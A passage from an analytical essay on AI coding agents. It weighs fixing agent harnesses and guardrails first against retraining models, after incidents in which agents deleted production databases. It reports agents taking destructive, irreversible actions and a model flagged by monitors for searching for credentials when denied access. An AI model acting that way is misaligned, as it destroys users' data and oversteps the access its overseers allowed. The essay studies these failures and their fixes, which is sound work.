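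A large enough penalty for lost files would outweigh this, and the values of k and q here are invented. There is also no evidence that Composer checks less than other models. The example only shows how developers who want a fast agent can unintentionally train it to be less cautious.

Astra's results suggest that the conflict can be reduced. OpenAI built Astra for demanding work, and it still had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's coding tasks. But the conflict remains, because monitors flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, which is what a persistent agent does when it is denied access. Persistence seems to make retraining both harder and more necessary.

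### The dispute over fixing the harness first

Engineers who favor fixing the harness first argue that a limit should hold however the model behaves. Abdelwahab made this case for Railway in an article whose title ends "Guardrails fix that". Willison, who doubted that auto mode was enough, preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Masad's use of "categorically" fits this view too. The argument is strong for rare and disastrous errors. A model that will be more careful in two months doesn't help a user whose database is at risk now, and nobody can know in advance that the new model will be careful in that user's situation.

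The opposing worry is that a harness repair ends the public complaint but leaves the model's faulty behavior to carry over into the next product. Among the vendors, OpenAI comes closest to this view, writing that its safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models" as capabilities increase. Trębacz and colleagues, who built one of the most widely used harness protections, call it a compromise and want agents with enough common sense to hold the same permissions as employees. Neither accuses a vendor of using the harness to put off work on the model. That charge is an inference from incentives, though the PocketOS case gives it some support. Nine months after Replit separated its databases, a newer Claude model in a different company's harness deleted another production database.

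However, the dates don't support the charge against OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI was already training its coding models not to overwrite users' work in November 2025, before the most publicized losses involving Codex. Anthropic reported on destructive actions by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before the PocketOS incident. Both companies worked on their models and harnesses at the same time. The charge makes less sense for Replit, which had no way to retrain Claude. It would be fair to ask Replit to publish how often each model it rents destroys data, and to consider those rates when choosing a default.

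Vendors and developers can also put off work on the harness because they expect a better model. Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, recalls that before Anthropic's Claude Fable it "felt silly" to spend much time improving a coding harness, because the next model would cost the same or less and cover up most of the problems. Fable's high cost changed his view. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, expects models to keep taking over harness functions, so that engineers can delete the parts they no longer need.

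Breunig and McAteer write mainly about how well agents work, and for that purpose deleting old harness code makes sense. If a developer wrongly assumes that a model no longer needs help with planning, the worst result is usually a poor plan, but the same mistake about a safeguard can destroy someone's files. OpenAI took that risk when it dropped the cautionary prompt for GPT-5.6, and within about a week of the release it was adding instructions and checks to the harness again.
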